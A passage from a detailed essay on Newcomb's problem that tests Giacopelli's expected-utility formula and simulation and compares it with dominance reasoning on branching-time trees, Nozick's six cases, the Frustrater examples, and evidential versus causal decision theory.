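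The program didn't exist, and the points were worth only around a dollar, so this is weak evidence about what people would do for a million. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule, applied to the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. They chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, so its real accuracy is probably lower. Even so, its accuracy was well above the threshold, which suggests that a simple predictor could be good enough for the formula to favour one-boxing.

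### What the player knows

A pair of rates that is correct for a population may be wrong for a particular player. For Neal's two groups, the majority-rule predictor has rates of 0.894 and 0.733, which are far into the blue area. With these rates, the formula gives 733,000 for one-boxing and 116,000 for two-boxing.

Suppose a player knows the predictor's method and knows that she belongs to the first group. She can work out that her box is empty before she decides. The probability of a full box is 0 whichever choice she makes, so her rates are p1 = 1 and p2 = 0. A player who knows that he is in the second group can work out that his box is full, so his rates are p1 = 0 and p2 = 1. Both players are on the independence line, where two-boxing gains 10,000. Every player could be in this position, even though the population as a whole is in the blue area.

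Neal concludes that players who know this much no longer face Newcomb's problem. He requires that nothing a player knows should change the probability that the forecast is right, given the player's choice. He raises the same objection to a published story about a game-show contestant, a graduate student in philosophy, who says the oracle asked her only whether she studied philosophy. If she knows how philosophy students choose, she can deduce what is in the box, and the oracle's 99 per cent accuracy doesn't help the case for taking only one box.

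So p1 and p2 must be the player's own probabilities, given everything the player knows. A long record of correct forecasts is good evidence for these values only if the player has no special information about how the predictor would treat someone like him. Giacopelli doesn't discuss where his rates come from, and his program takes them as inputs.

### The program

To test the formula, Giacopelli wrote a short MATLAB program. He couldn't simulate the game along the player's time line or the filler's, because on both the filler acts before the player chooses, and the program would need a real oracle to predict the choice. On the oracle's own time line, the choice comes before the forecast, so an ordinary program can simulate the game. He calls this reordering "time unfolding".

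In slightly more readable form, one play of the game goes like this:

```
choice   = "one box" or "both boxes"      (set by hand)
p        = p2 if choice is "one box", otherwise p1
u        = a random number between 0 and 1
forecast = choice if u < p, otherwise the other option
box      = full if forecast is "one box", otherwise empty
payoff   = the entry in the payoff table for this box and this choice
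```

Suppose we set the choice to "both boxes" and p1 to 0.9. If the random number is 0.35, it is below 0.9, so the forecast is "both boxes", the opaque box stays empty and the player gets 10,000. If the random number is 0.96, the forecast is "one box", the box is full and the player gets 1,010,000.

Giacopelli sets the player's choice by hand, runs the game many times, averages the payoffs, and then does the same for the other choice, so the player in this program doesn't deliberate. The oracle reads the choice that has just been entered and reports it correctly or incorrectly, as if by tossing a biased coin.

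Giacopelli's listing also has lines for the entangled events. One copies the choice to its twin before the payout, and another copies the result to its twin afterwards. Using the original choice and result instead would give exactly the same payoffs. The program would then take only the order of its steps from the graph, and anyone simulating a forecast with a given accuracy for each choice would probably use that order anyway.

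A program could start with the player's disposition to choose one way or the other, rather than with the choice itself. The predictor would read that disposition with some error, then fill the box or leave it empty before the player chooses. A program of this kind will be useful below.

### Fifty thousand plays

Giacopelli reports averages over 50,000 plays for the random predictor and the perfect one:

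| | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Random predictor, formula | 510,000 | 500,000 |
| Random predictor, program | 516,480 | 496,560 |
| Perfect predictor, formula | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Perfect predictor, program | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The match in the last two rows is perfect because both rates are 1, so the random number makes no difference and, as Giacopelli observes, the program is deterministic. Playing once would have given the same averages as playing 50,000 times.

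In the random case, the averages should be close to the formula's values but not identical, and we can work out how close. Each payoff is either 500,000 above its expected value or 500,000 below it, with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 500,000. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an average and the expected value, is this figure divided by the square root of the number of plays. For 50,000 independent plays it is

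500,000 / √50,000 ≈ 2,236.

The one-boxing average is 3,440 too low, about 1.5 standard errors, which is unremarkable. The two-boxing average is 6,480 too high, about 2.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about four times in a thousand.

This calculation assumes 50,000 plays for each choice, which Giacopelli doesn't make explicit. If the two choices split the 50,000 plays evenly, the standard error would be 3,162 and the larger gap would be only about 2 standard errors.

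It also assumes that the plays were independent, which there is reason to doubt. The program's first command, rng('shuffle'), restarts MATLAB's random number generator from a seed based on the current time. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, warns against this in *Control Random Number Generation* when several processes (called workers) run in parallel, as Giacopelli's did. It adds that numbers from separately seeded sequences aren't necessarily independent. If two workers start with the same seed, they produce the same random numbers, so the second provides no new data.

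The averages are weak evidence that something like this happened. With 50,000 plays for each choice, they correspond to exactly 25,324 full boxes for two-boxing and 24,828 for one-boxing. Both numbers are multiples of four, as they would always be if four workers had identical seeds, but two unrelated numbers would also both be multiples of four one time in sixteen. If identical seeds are the explanation, there were only 12,500 independent plays for each choice, the standard error was about 4,470, and neither average is surprising.

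The errors happen to fall in opposite directions, so the program shows two-boxing ahead by 19,920, nearly twice the true lead of 10,000, though it still ranks the two choices correctly. Giacopelli gives no standard errors, and a reader who relied on the simulated figures would overestimate the advantage of two-boxing with a random predictor.

### What the agreement tests

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent plays approaches the expected value of a single play. The program draws the forecast so that a two-boxer's box is empty with probability p1 and full with probability 1 − p1. The average payoff for two-boxing therefore approaches 10,000 p1 + 1,010,000 (1 − p1), which is the expected-utility formula. The same reasoning applies to one-boxing.

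Agreement between the formula and the program shows that Giacopelli did the algebra correctly and that the code has no serious mistakes, which is worth checking. But both use the same probabilities, so their results will agree even if those are the wrong probabilities for deciding what to do.

The same argument turns up outside academic papers. The opening post of *Using code for Newcomb's problem*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, offers a simulation in R to settle the dispute. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time and 1,000 dollars in the visible box, the simulated one-boxers average about 990,000 dollars and the two-boxers about 11,000. The writer thinks two-boxers can defend their choice only by denying basic probability. Someone soon replied that the program addresses the wrong question, since Newcomb's problem is about which choice to make, not about finding a probability,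 and the argument for two-boxing typically doesn't involve probability.

The thread also unintentionally shows how much the result depends on what the programmer chooses to compute. Its author asks how often a randomly chosen one-boxer ends up richer than a randomly chosen two-boxer. This happens only when the forecast is right about both, so its probability is the square of the accuracy, which exceeds one half only when the accuracy is above about 71 per cent. At 70 per cent, one-boxers win less than half of these comparisons, although they average 700,000 dollars and two-boxers average 301,000. The code is correct for both the average and the comparison, but the author has to argue separately about which one matters.

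In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer called Erica argue for the first kind of simulation. She has just won a million dollars on a game show, and she tells Chloe, a two-boxer who won a thousand, to imagine making the choice repeatedly. With a predictor that is 90 per cent reliable, one-boxing would bring 900,000 dollars on average and two-boxing 101,000. Erica thinks the long run helps because it turns an uncertain choice into a nearly certain one.

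Chloe accepts the arithmetic but thinks the comparison is unfair. The box holds a million nine times out of ten in Erica's long run, but only one time in ten in Chloe's. Chloe thinks Erica ends up richer because she has more money in front of her to begin with. In Chloe's view, they should "equalize the opportunities" and ask what each choice would bring in the same long run. A program can make this comparison too.

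### A program that keeps the boxes

Suppose there are 1,000 people, 500 disposed to take one box and 500 disposed to take both. The predictor reads each person's disposition correctly 90 per cent of the time. For round numbers, assume it is right about exactly 450 people in each group. The filler then fills boxes for 450 people disposed to take one box and 50 disposed to take both, leaving the other 500 boxes empty.

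In the first case, everyone acts on their disposition. The 500 one-boxers receive 450 million in total, an average of 900,000. Among the two-boxers, 50 get 1,010,000 and 450 get 10,000, an average of 110,000. The formula gives these averages for p1 = p2 = 0.9, and Giacopelli's program would too, apart from sampling error.

The program then goes through the same 1,000 boxes twice more, without changing their contents. On the first pass everyone takes only the opaque box. Half of the boxes are full, so the average is 500,000. On the second pass everyone takes both boxes, and the average is 510,000.

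| | If they take one box | If they take both |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people disposed to one-box | 900,000 | 910,000 |
| 500 people disposed to two-box | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| All 1,000 | 500,000 | 510,000 |

Giacopelli's program compares the 900,000 at the top left with the 110,000 in the second row on the right. The frozen program compares the two numbers in each row. The right-hand number is always 10,000 higher because each person has the same opaque box on both passes and takes an extra 10,000 on one of them. This gap has no sampling error, since different luck for the predictor would have changed both numbers in a row by the same amount.

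The averages in the last row depend on how many people there are of each kind. With 900 people disposed to one-box and 100 to two-box, 820 boxes would be full, and the averages would be 820,000 and 830,000. The frozen program therefore requires q, the overall probability of a full box, which Giacopelli's program never uses. Changing q raises or lowers both averages equally, so the gap between them stays at 10,000.

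In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis explains the reasoning behind the freezing. Two-boxers hold that they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is already there. Someone disposed to two-box probably has an empty box, and can't swap it for a one-boxer's full box by leaving the 10,000 behind.

A one-boxer can object that the frozen program violates the problem's assumption that the predictor is accurate. When all 1,000 people take one box, the forecast is right for only the 500 whose boxes are full. When they all take both, it is again right for only half of them. Since the predictor does no better than chance on those two passes, two-boxing comes out 10,000 ahead, as expected, just as it does on the independence line.

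The two-boxer can reply that the forecasts were 90 per cent accurate about what people were actually going to do, and that the extra passes only show what would have happened if they had done something else. For example, if one of the 500 people disposed to one-box changes her mind after the filler has finished and takes both boxes, while the other 999 act as expected, she can expect 910,000 instead of 900,000, and the predictor's overall record hardly changes.

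But this reply assumes that the predictor read only her earlier disposition. If it is also 90 per cent accurate about people who change their minds at the last moment, a person who switches to two-boxing should expect her box to be empty, and her earlier disposition is no longer a good guide to what is in it. She then belongs in the second row of the table, not the first, as she had thought. The two-boxer will answer that, whichever row she is in, she gets 10,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

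Both programs use the same payoffs and the same 90 per cent accuracy. When we change the choice in Giacopelli's program, we run it again from the start, and it draws a new forecast and fills the box again, whereas the other program leaves the box as it was. A programmer has to decide whether changing the choice reruns the forecast or leaves the box alone before the computer can calculate any averages.

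## Dominance on a tree of histories

In a tree of branching time, the past is fixed and the future is open. A player who considers a different choice goes back only as far as the moment of choosing, so the contents of the box stay the same. The logician Nuel Belnap and his colleagues built a theory of action on trees of this kind, and the philosopher John Horty added values and a dominance rule. Their definitions let us state the two-box argument exactly and find where a one-boxer has to disagree.

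### Moments, histories and choice cells

A moment is the state of the whole world at an instant. Moments are ordered from earlier to later, and the order branches only towards the future, so each moment has one past and may have several futures. A history is a line of moments running the whole length of the tree, so the word still means a complete course of events, as it did earlier.

Several histories can pass through the same moment. For example, a history in which a coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails share the moments before the toss but none after it. A statement about the future can therefore be true on one history through a moment and false on another. A statement is settled at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. "The coin will land heads" isn't settled before the toss, but "the coin landed heads" is settled once the coin has landed heads.

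An agent's options at a moment divide the histories through that moment into sets that Belnap and Horty call choice cells. Each history belongs to exactly one cell. The agent chooses a cell, but if it contains several histories, she cannot choose which of them occurs. For example, if she accepts a bet on a coin toss, she rules out every history in which she declines, but heads and tails both remain possible.

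Two histories that still share a later moment must belong to the same cell, because nobody can choose between them yet. For example, a diner can choose on Monday whether to book a table for Tuesday, but she can't yet choose between the soup and the salad she will be offered there.

An agent *sees to it* that something happens if it happens on every history in the cell the agent picks. A stricter version also requires that the outcome was not already settled, so that no one counts as seeing to it that two and two make four.

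### Horty's ordering

Horty gives each history a value. He then divides the histories through a moment into states, based on factors the agent can't influence, and compares the agent's choices within each state. One choice is at least as good as another if, in every state, each history it allows is at least as valuable as each history the other allows. It dominates the other if it is also strictly better in at least one state. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. When there are finitely many choices, the agent ought to see to whatever every optimal choice guarantees.

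Suppose a gambler has 5 euros and can bet them on heads in a fair coin toss, which will happen whether or not she bets. If she bets, she ends up with 10 euros on heads and nothing on tails. If she declines, she keeps her 5 euros.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

Neither option dominates, because betting is better under heads and declining is better under tails. Both are therefore optimal, and the gambler has no obligation either way. Raising the prize to 12 euros would give betting an expected value of 6, but betting still would not dominate. If losers got their 5 euros back, betting would dominate, because it would be better under heads and no worse under tails.

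The comparison by heads and tails requires the toss to be causally independent of the bet. Horty's condition for this independence has two parts. The weaker part requires every option to be possible together with every state. The stronger part requires that the state would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. Horty applied both parts to what other agents choose at the same moment, and a later extension of his theory treats coin tosses and dice in the same way.

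The gambler's coin satisfies both parts because someone tosses it whether or not she accepts the bet. If she tossed it herself, and only after accepting, it would satisfy neither. The histories in which she declines would contain no toss, so "heads" and "tails" would not divide those histories.

We can check the weaker part by looking for missing branches. The stronger part concerns what would have happened, which we can't determine from the branches alone. For simultaneous choices, Horty thinks it reasonable to infer the stronger part from the weaker one, since neither agent can act on what the other is doing. A one-boxer may want to dispute this kind of inference in Newcomb's problem.

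### The Newcomb tree

The tree below is a new application of Horty's definitions to Newcomb's problem, using Giacopelli's payoffs. None of the works discussed so far draws the problem with choice cells.

```
filler acts --+-- box full ---+-- one box        1,000,000
              |               +-- both boxes     1,010,000
              |
              +-- box empty --+-- one box                0
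                              +-- both boxes        10,000
```

All four histories pass through the moment at which the filler acts. The filler has two cells there, one for filling the box and one for leaving it empty. The player has no choice yet, because the two histories with a full box split only later, as do the two with an empty box.

The player chooses at one of two later moments. At the full-box moment, it is settled that the million is in the box. Two histories remain, each in its own cell. The cell for taking one box is worth 1,000,000, and the cell for taking both is worth 1,010,000. At the empty-box moment, the corresponding cells are worth 0 and 10,000. Two-boxing therefore dominates by 10,000 at both moments.

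In the usual payoff table, "full" and "empty" are two states that the player compares. On this tree they are different moments, and no history through the full-box moment has an empty box. We don't need to argue separately that the contents are independent of the choice, because this follows from the rule that the past doesn't branch and our decision to put the filling of the box in the past. A one-boxer who thinks that the choice in some way affects the contents can accept Horty's ordering, but has to reject this tree.

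In a letter to Gardner's column, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar questioned this step. He suggested that the box may be neither full nor empty until the player opens it, just as an electron in the two-slit experiment may not have gone through one slit or the other. Nozick replied by imagining a box that is transparent on the far side, so that someone can look into it for a week before the player chooses. He thought this didn't make the decision problem significantly different. The onlooker knows which of the two later moments is the actual one, and in either case can see that a player who leaves the visible box gives up 10,000 euros.

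The player lacks this knowledge. Game theorists put moments that a player can't tell apart into a single "information set", but Horty's rule applies to whichever moment is actual, regardless of what the agent knows, so it can give advice that nobody could follow. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give an example with three closed boxes. The middle box holds 9 dollars, one outer box holds 10 dollars, and the other is empty. The chooser can't tell which outer box has the money. By Horty's rule, the chooser ought to take the box with the 10 dollars. Spencer and Wells agree that this is what the chooser "objectively" ought to do, but they think it is rational to take the 9.

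In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better at both later moments, so a player can follow Horty's rule without knowing what is in the box.

We could also draw the filler and the player as acting at the same moment. All four histories would then pass through that moment, and the filler's two options would serve as states. Two-boxing would again dominate, but only because we compared full-box histories with each other and empty-box histories with each other. Without this division, the one-box cell would hold outcomes of 1,000,000 and 0, and the two-box cell would hold outcomes of 1,010,000 and 10,000. Neither would dominate, since the best result of one-boxing is better than the worst result of two-boxing.

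### A predictor that cannot be wrong

If an error is impossible, two of the four histories disappear:

```
filler acts --+-- box full ------ one box        1,000,000
              |
              +-- box empty ----- both boxes        10,000
```

Each later moment now has only one continuation. It is settled that the player will take one box at the full-box moment and both at the empty-box moment. The player has a single cell at each moment, so there are no alternatives to compare for dominance.

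The loss of dominance does not help the one-boxer. The two remaining histories still differ greatly, but they split when the filler acts, and at that point the filler can choose between them and the player can't. The filler therefore controls the choice that they were supposed to forecast. In Belnap's terms, by putting in the million the filler sees to it that the player will take one box, even on the stricter version, because this wasn't settled beforehand.

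We can avoid this odd result by adding an earlier fork, where something in the player's upbringing or brain settles the choice. The filler then has only one option, since the forecast has to match what is already settled. But the player still has no choice at the later moment.

A predictor that is "never wrong" may still be capable of error. If so, all four histories stay on the tree, and two-boxing dominates as before. Even an error with a probability of zero may be possible. A dart has zero probability of landing on any given mathematical point of a board, yet it lands on one. Giacopelli's perfect predictor has accuracy rates of 1 for both choices, which doesn't determine whether the tree has two histories or four. His formula puts one-boxing 990,000 ahead in either case, whereas dominance can be used to choose only if there are four histories, when it supports two-boxing.

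Some readers will object that a player with only one possible continuation can still make a choice. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that a decision can be free even if earlier events determined it. Nozick had some sympathy for a view like this. When some of the letter writers argued that nearly certain prediction rules out genuine choice, he replied that this is hard to maintain because choices appear to be what the predictor predicts. He added that predictability doesn't imply that earlier causes fix the decision, since a predictor might see ahead in time.

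A compatibilist can't use choice cells to say what the player's options are, because cells contain only histories that are still possible. The compatibilist needs another account of what the player would get by acting differently, and defenders of two-boxing have found it difficult to give one. Arif Ahmed argued that causal decision theory, which most two-boxers rely on, gives wrong answers when choices are predetermined. Sandgren and Williamson responded in 2021 with a modified version of the theory, meant to avoid Ahmed's counterexamples, allow for choice in a determined world, and recommend two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks it does well on the first two aims but doubts that it achieves the third.

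### Sorting by whether the forecast is right

Nozick's column also includes the table with the states "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", in which neither choice dominates. Many of the letter writers thought this table refuted the dominance argument, because they held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only if the states are probabilistically independent of the choice.

With Giacopelli's two accuracy rates we can check when each pair of states passes this test. "Full" and "empty" pass on the independence line, where

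p2 = 1 − p1.

"Right" and "wrong" pass when the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, so that

p1 = p2.

Both equations hold only if the two rates are 0.5. If both rates are 0.9, the pair "right" and "wrong" passes, but the pair "full" and "empty" fails. Both pairs fail with Neal's majority-rule predictor, whose rates were 0.894 and 0.733, so someone who accepts the letter writers' restriction can't use either table to look for dominance.

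The causal test gives a different result. At the full-box moment, the forecast is right in the history where the player takes one box and wrong in the history where the player takes both, so even the weaker part of Horty's condition fails. It also fails at the empty-box moment, with the choices reversed. Once the box's contents are set, the player's choice determines whether the forecast was right, so a two-boxer won't accept "right" and "wrong" as states to hold fixed while comparing the options.

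A bad choice of states can also create dominance where there should be none. Nozick's original essay illustrates this with a horse race. With simple stakes, suppose a bettor can back the favourite, which has an 80 per cent chance of winning, or the only other horse in the race:

| | The bettor's horse wins | The bettor's horse loses |
|---|---|---|
| Back the outsider | 100 | −10 |
| Back the favourite | 90 | −20 |

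The outsider is better in both columns, but backing the favourite is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 20 = 68 on average, and backing the outsider is worth only 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. The table is misleading because the choice of horse affects whether the bettor's horse wins. If we sort the outcomes by which horse wins, neither bet dominates.

The race is an easy case because both tests reject the states in this table. In Newcomb's problem the two tests accept different states, so we can't decide which table to use just by pointing out that dominance depends on the table.

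### Nozick's six cases

Dominance can't conflict with expected utility when the states are probabilistically independent of the choice. If each state S has the same probability P(S) whichever act the agent performs, and v is the value of doing an act in a state, then

U(A) − U(B) = the sum over all states of P(S) × [v(A, S) − v(B, S)].

If A is better than B in every state, each bracketed difference in utility is positive, and so is the sum. Dominance and expected utility can therefore conflict only when the probabilities of the states differ between the acts. Nozick then asks whether the act influences the state or is merely evidence about it.

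His essay sorts decisions by this distinction and by whether some option dominates, which gives six cases:

| | One option dominates | No option dominates |
|---|---|---|
| The act influences the state, and the probabilities differ | I | II |
| No influence, but the probabilities differ | III | IV |
| No influence, and the probabilities are the same | V | VI |

In cases I and II, Nozick recommends maximising expected utility, using the probability of each state given the act. The man at the kerb who may break a driver's windows belongs in case I. In case III, Nozick recommends the dominant option. That case includes the son who wonders which man is his father and, in Nozick's view, Newcomb's player. Case IV has no dominant option, but he still objects to weighting the payoffs of different acts by different probabilities when the acts don't influence the state. Expected utility works uncontroversially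 in cases V and VI, and in case V it agrees with dominance.

Nozick used this scheme to criticise two earlier theories. Savage allowed dominance reasoning without restriction, which gives the wrong answer in case I. Jeffrey always used the probability of the state given the act, which Nozick thought wrong in cases III and IV.

Giacopelli is therefore right that there are six cases and that Nozick used both principles to deal with them. But these are six kinds of decision in general, and a given version of Newcomb's problem falls under only one. Giacopelli also reduces the six to two, according to whether the filler's response depends on the player's choice, but "depends" can mean two things. If it means that the choice influences the response, cases I and II form one group and the other four form a second, which on Nozick's view includes Newcomb's player. If it means only that the response's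 probabilities differ with the choice, cases I to IV go together, and the player is in the same group as the driver.

Giacopelli must mean the second, since his formula uses the probability of each content of the box given the choice, and he describes the response as uncorrelated with the choice when p1 + p2 = 1. Merging the two columns of the table is harmless where the probabilities are the same, as the equation above shows. But merging the first two rows loses the distinction Nozick introduced to separate decisions like the son's from decisions like the driver's.

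We can see the effect by applying Giacopelli's kind of calculation to the son. Suppose the scholar's life gives him 10 more units of utility than baseball, and the disease would lower his utility by 1,000. Suppose also that his probability of having the disease is 0.9 given that he goes to graduate school and 0.1 given that he plays baseball. The expected utility of graduate school is then 10 − 900 = −890, and that of baseball is −100. According to the formula, he should play baseball, which is the reasoning Nozick called wild. Anyone who wants to use the formula for all six cases must either accept this conclusion or explain why these aren't the son's real probabilities.

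Nozick himself noticed a promising explanation of the second kind. The son already knows he prefers scholarship, and this preference should be as good a sign of the inherited tendency as his choice. If he plays baseball only to avoid bad news, his choice doesn't make it less likely that he has the gene. He should then assign the same probability to having the gene whichever act he chooses, which moves him from case III to case V, where studying is the right choice on every theory. Nozick thought a better example would need a tendency that shows itself only in the decision, even a decision reached by this roundabout reasoning, and he wasn't sure how to fill in the details coherently. Newcomb's predictor is supposed to foresee the decision however the player reaches it, so this explanation doesn't easily carry over to the boxes.

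Nozick discussed only cases with two options, and he set aside mixed situations, in which some acts influence the state and others don't. Dominance has a further problem when there are more than two options.

### Two-boxers who reject causal dominance

Spencer and Wells think the player should take both boxes, but they reject causal dominance, the last step of the usual argument for doing so. Causal dominance rules out any option that does worse than another in every state the choice can't affect.

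Spencer and Wells start with a case that has no dominant option. A predictor called the Frustrater offers an envelope with 40 dollars and two closed boxes, A and B, which together hold 100 dollars. The player may take only one of the three. If the Frustrater expected her to take A, the whole 100 dollars is in B, and if it expected her to take B, the whole 100 dollars is in A. If it expected her to take the envelope, each box holds 50 dollars. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope.

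Causal decision theory averages the payoffs using probabilities that don't depend on what the player does, so the expected values of A and B must add up to 100. At least one of them is worth 50 or more, so the envelope can't rank first. But a player who settles on that box has good reason to think it is empty.

The Semi-Frustrater turns this into a problem for dominance. The player presses a white button or a black one, with her right hand or her left, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds 100 dollars and the other is empty. The predictor put the money in the box of the colour it expected her not to press. Using the right hand earns an extra 5 dollars. However, the predictor scanned only half of her brain, so it is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 per cent reliable about left-handed ones.

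| | 100 in the white box | 100 in the black box | Average, given the predictor's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | 105 | 5 | 15 |
| White, left hand | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Black, right hand | 5 | 105 | 15 |
| Black, left hand | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Whichever box has the money, pressing either button with the right hand brings 5 dollars more than pressing it with the left. Both left-handed options are therefore causally dominated. Spencer and Wells nevertheless hold that the player is rationally required to use her left hand, whichever button she presses.

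This looks very much like an argument for one-boxing, since people who press with the left hand end up richer on average, as one-boxers do. Spencer and Wells see two differences. One is that Chloe's complaint to Erica doesn't apply here. She complained that one-boxers end up richer because they usually have more money in front of them to begin with. Every player of the Semi-Frustrater game chooses in a room that contains exactly 105 dollars, so right-handers who do badly can't blame it on having less money available.

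Newcomb's Problem and the Semi-Frustrater case also differ in what the player can know while deciding. In Newcomb's Problem, she can be confident that she will take both boxes and still see that taking both is the better option. Against the Semi-Frustrater, a player who becomes confident that she will press white with her right hand should expect the money to be in the black box, so her option no longer looks best. The same happens if she switches to black. Spencer and Wells say she lacks "stable access" to the best option, and that a standard can't guide her if following it makes her think she is failing it.

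They replace causal dominance with a narrower principle about an option's actual value, which is the value of the outcome that would result from choosing it. If someone is in a position to know which option has the highest actual value, and would still be in that position if she chose it, she ought to choose it. Newcomb's player doesn't know whether taking both boxes is worth 10,000 or 1,010,000, but she knows that it is worth more than taking one, and she would still know this after deciding to take both. So she should take both.

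A one-boxer has to reject actual value as the standard. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that the standard could instead be the value the chooser would expect from an option if she knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem those facts don't include the contents of the box, so one-boxing comes out best. Spencer and Wells answer with the Frustrater. If box A in fact holds 100 dollars, taking A seems objectively best, but Ahmed's standard favors the envelope with 40. This is a fair point about how we ordinarily use "best". A convinced one-boxer might still reply that the ordinary use already takes the contents as fixed, and that the two sides disagree about whether to do so.

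Other replies defend causal decision theory itself. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, attributes the envelope's appeal to a wish to play safe. Causalists can either build risk aversion into their theory or call it irrational and stop trusting the intuition. Under the first option, a player who thinks A and B equally likely to hold the 100 dollars might weight the better result by the square of its probability. Box A would then be worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 dollars to her, less than the envelope.

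Rhys Borchert analyses the case using imprecise probabilities. The player knows how reliable the Frustrater is given each choice, but before she decides, she may have no evidence that fixes how likely box A is to hold the money. This probability is the quantity q from the frozen program, applied to box A. If it has no precise value, the usual causal calculation can't be done, but a calculation using the probabilities given each choice still can. Borchert concludes that whether the rule of maximising utility applies to a case may depend on which theory of utility we accept.

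Neither reply removes the counterexample to dominance. If the button is the same, the right hand pays 5 dollars more than the left wherever the money is, so a player who gives extra weight to bad results still prefers the right hand. Uncertainty about q doesn't change this preference either, because the 5 dollars don't depend on q. Solomon recognises that risk aversion can't explain every problem of this kind.

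Someone who wants to keep causal dominance can instead accept that the player should use her right hand. Spencer and Wells give this reply some support, because they grant that a player who knows that one option causally dominates another can also know, stably, that its actual value is higher. A player about to press white with her left hand knows that her right hand would earn 5 dollars more, and she goes on knowing it whatever she decides. Spencer and Wells hold that this comparison is irrelevant unless she can also stably identify the best of the four options, but a defender of dominance will ask why that further knowledge is needed. Newcomb's problem has only two options, so knowing which is better is the same as knowing which is best, and Spencer and Wells can recommend taking two boxes without answering that question.

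## Evidential and causal expected utility on the same four histories

A player can reach the two-box answer without appealing to dominance, by maximising expected utility with different probabilities from Giacopelli's. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, she averages the payoffs of each act and chooses the act with the higher average. The theories differ in how much weight each history gets in that average.

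### Jeffrey's weights

Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's kind of expected utility. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of the formula that suits a payoff table. If v(A, S) is the value of doing act A in state S, then

U(A) = the sum over all states S of P(S | A) × v(A, S).

Giacopelli uses this formula for two acts and two states, with p1 and p2 as two of the four conditional probabilities. He doesn't mention Jeffrey, and he calls it "the Expected Utility Function", although there are others.

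An act's evidential expected utility measures how welcome it would be to learn that one will do it. Learning that she will take one box would be excellent news for Newcomb's player, because it would be strong evidence that the million is in the opaque box.

The formula also gives the same result however she groups the histories into states. If the states are "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", one-boxing is worth p2 × 1,000,000 + (1 − p2) × 0, and two-boxing is worth p1 × 10,000 + (1 − p1) × 1,010,000, as before. An evidentialist therefore doesn't have to decide which of Nozick's two tables is correct. The textbook chapter lists another advantage, which is that probabilistic independence has a precise definition, whereas many philosophers find the idea of causal influence obscure.

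### The causal weights

In May 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had just come across Nozick's essay, suggested a different weight in a note that later appeared as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980). He replaced the probability of S given A with the probability of a conditional sentence:

U(A) = the sum over all states S of P(A > S) × v(A, S),

where "A > S" means "if I did A, S would hold".

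The two probabilities often differ. The probability that someone is ill, given that they are sitting in a doctor's waiting room, is higher than average. But a passer-by who considers going in to escape the rain has no reason to believe that she would be ill if she did. Stalnaker thought that "only an ostrich" would treat an act as worth doing because it is evidence of a good outcome that it does not help cause.

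In Newcomb's problem, "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" have the same probability, q, which is the probability that the box is full. Two-boxing therefore has the higher causal expected utility. Stalnaker added that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. Taking one box would have changed the fair odds on that bet without changing what was in the box.

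Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal into a full theory. They start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. Their version works only if that question always has a definite answer. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows how it can fail when there is none. Suppose someone can pay 100 dollars for a bet that returns 1 dollar if a coin lands heads, but there is no fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose 99 dollars" and "if I took the bet, I would lose 100 dollars" both have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining.

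Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms avoided this by moving the causal information into the states. Their formula is

U(A) = the sum over all K of P(K) × V(A, K).

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. V(A, K) is the value of doing A if that account is true, averaged over any remaining chances. In the coin case, the bet has an equal chance under K of losing 99 or 100 dollars, so it is worth −99.50. Skyrms described K instead as a full account of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Gallow proves that the various formulas agree whenever each act would have a definite outcome, as in Newcomb's problem.

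The weight on each hypothesis K is the same whichever act the player chooses. Newcomb's problem needs only two such hypotheses, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", with probabilities q and 1 − q.

### Both calculations

The two theories agree about the payoffs of the four histories and differ only in the last two columns of this table:

| History | Payoff | Evidential weight | Causal weight |
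|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, box full | 1,000,000 | p2 | q |
| Takes one box, box empty | 0 | 1 − p2 | 1 − q |
| Takes both, box full | 1,010,000 | 1 − p1 | q |
| Takes both, box empty | 10,000 | p1 | 1 − q |

With the causal weights, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 q + 10,000. These are the values on the independence line, but they now hold for every predictor, however accurate. The player doesn't have to know q to choose. She can still work it out from the accuracy rates if she has a probability x that she will take one box:

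q = x p2 + (1 − x)(1 − p1).

If both rates are 0.9 and she is 90 per cent sure that she will take both boxes, q is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. One-boxing is then worth 180,000 to her and two-boxing 190,000.

With the evidential weights, two-boxing leads by

10,000 − 1,000,000 × [p2 − (1 − p1)].

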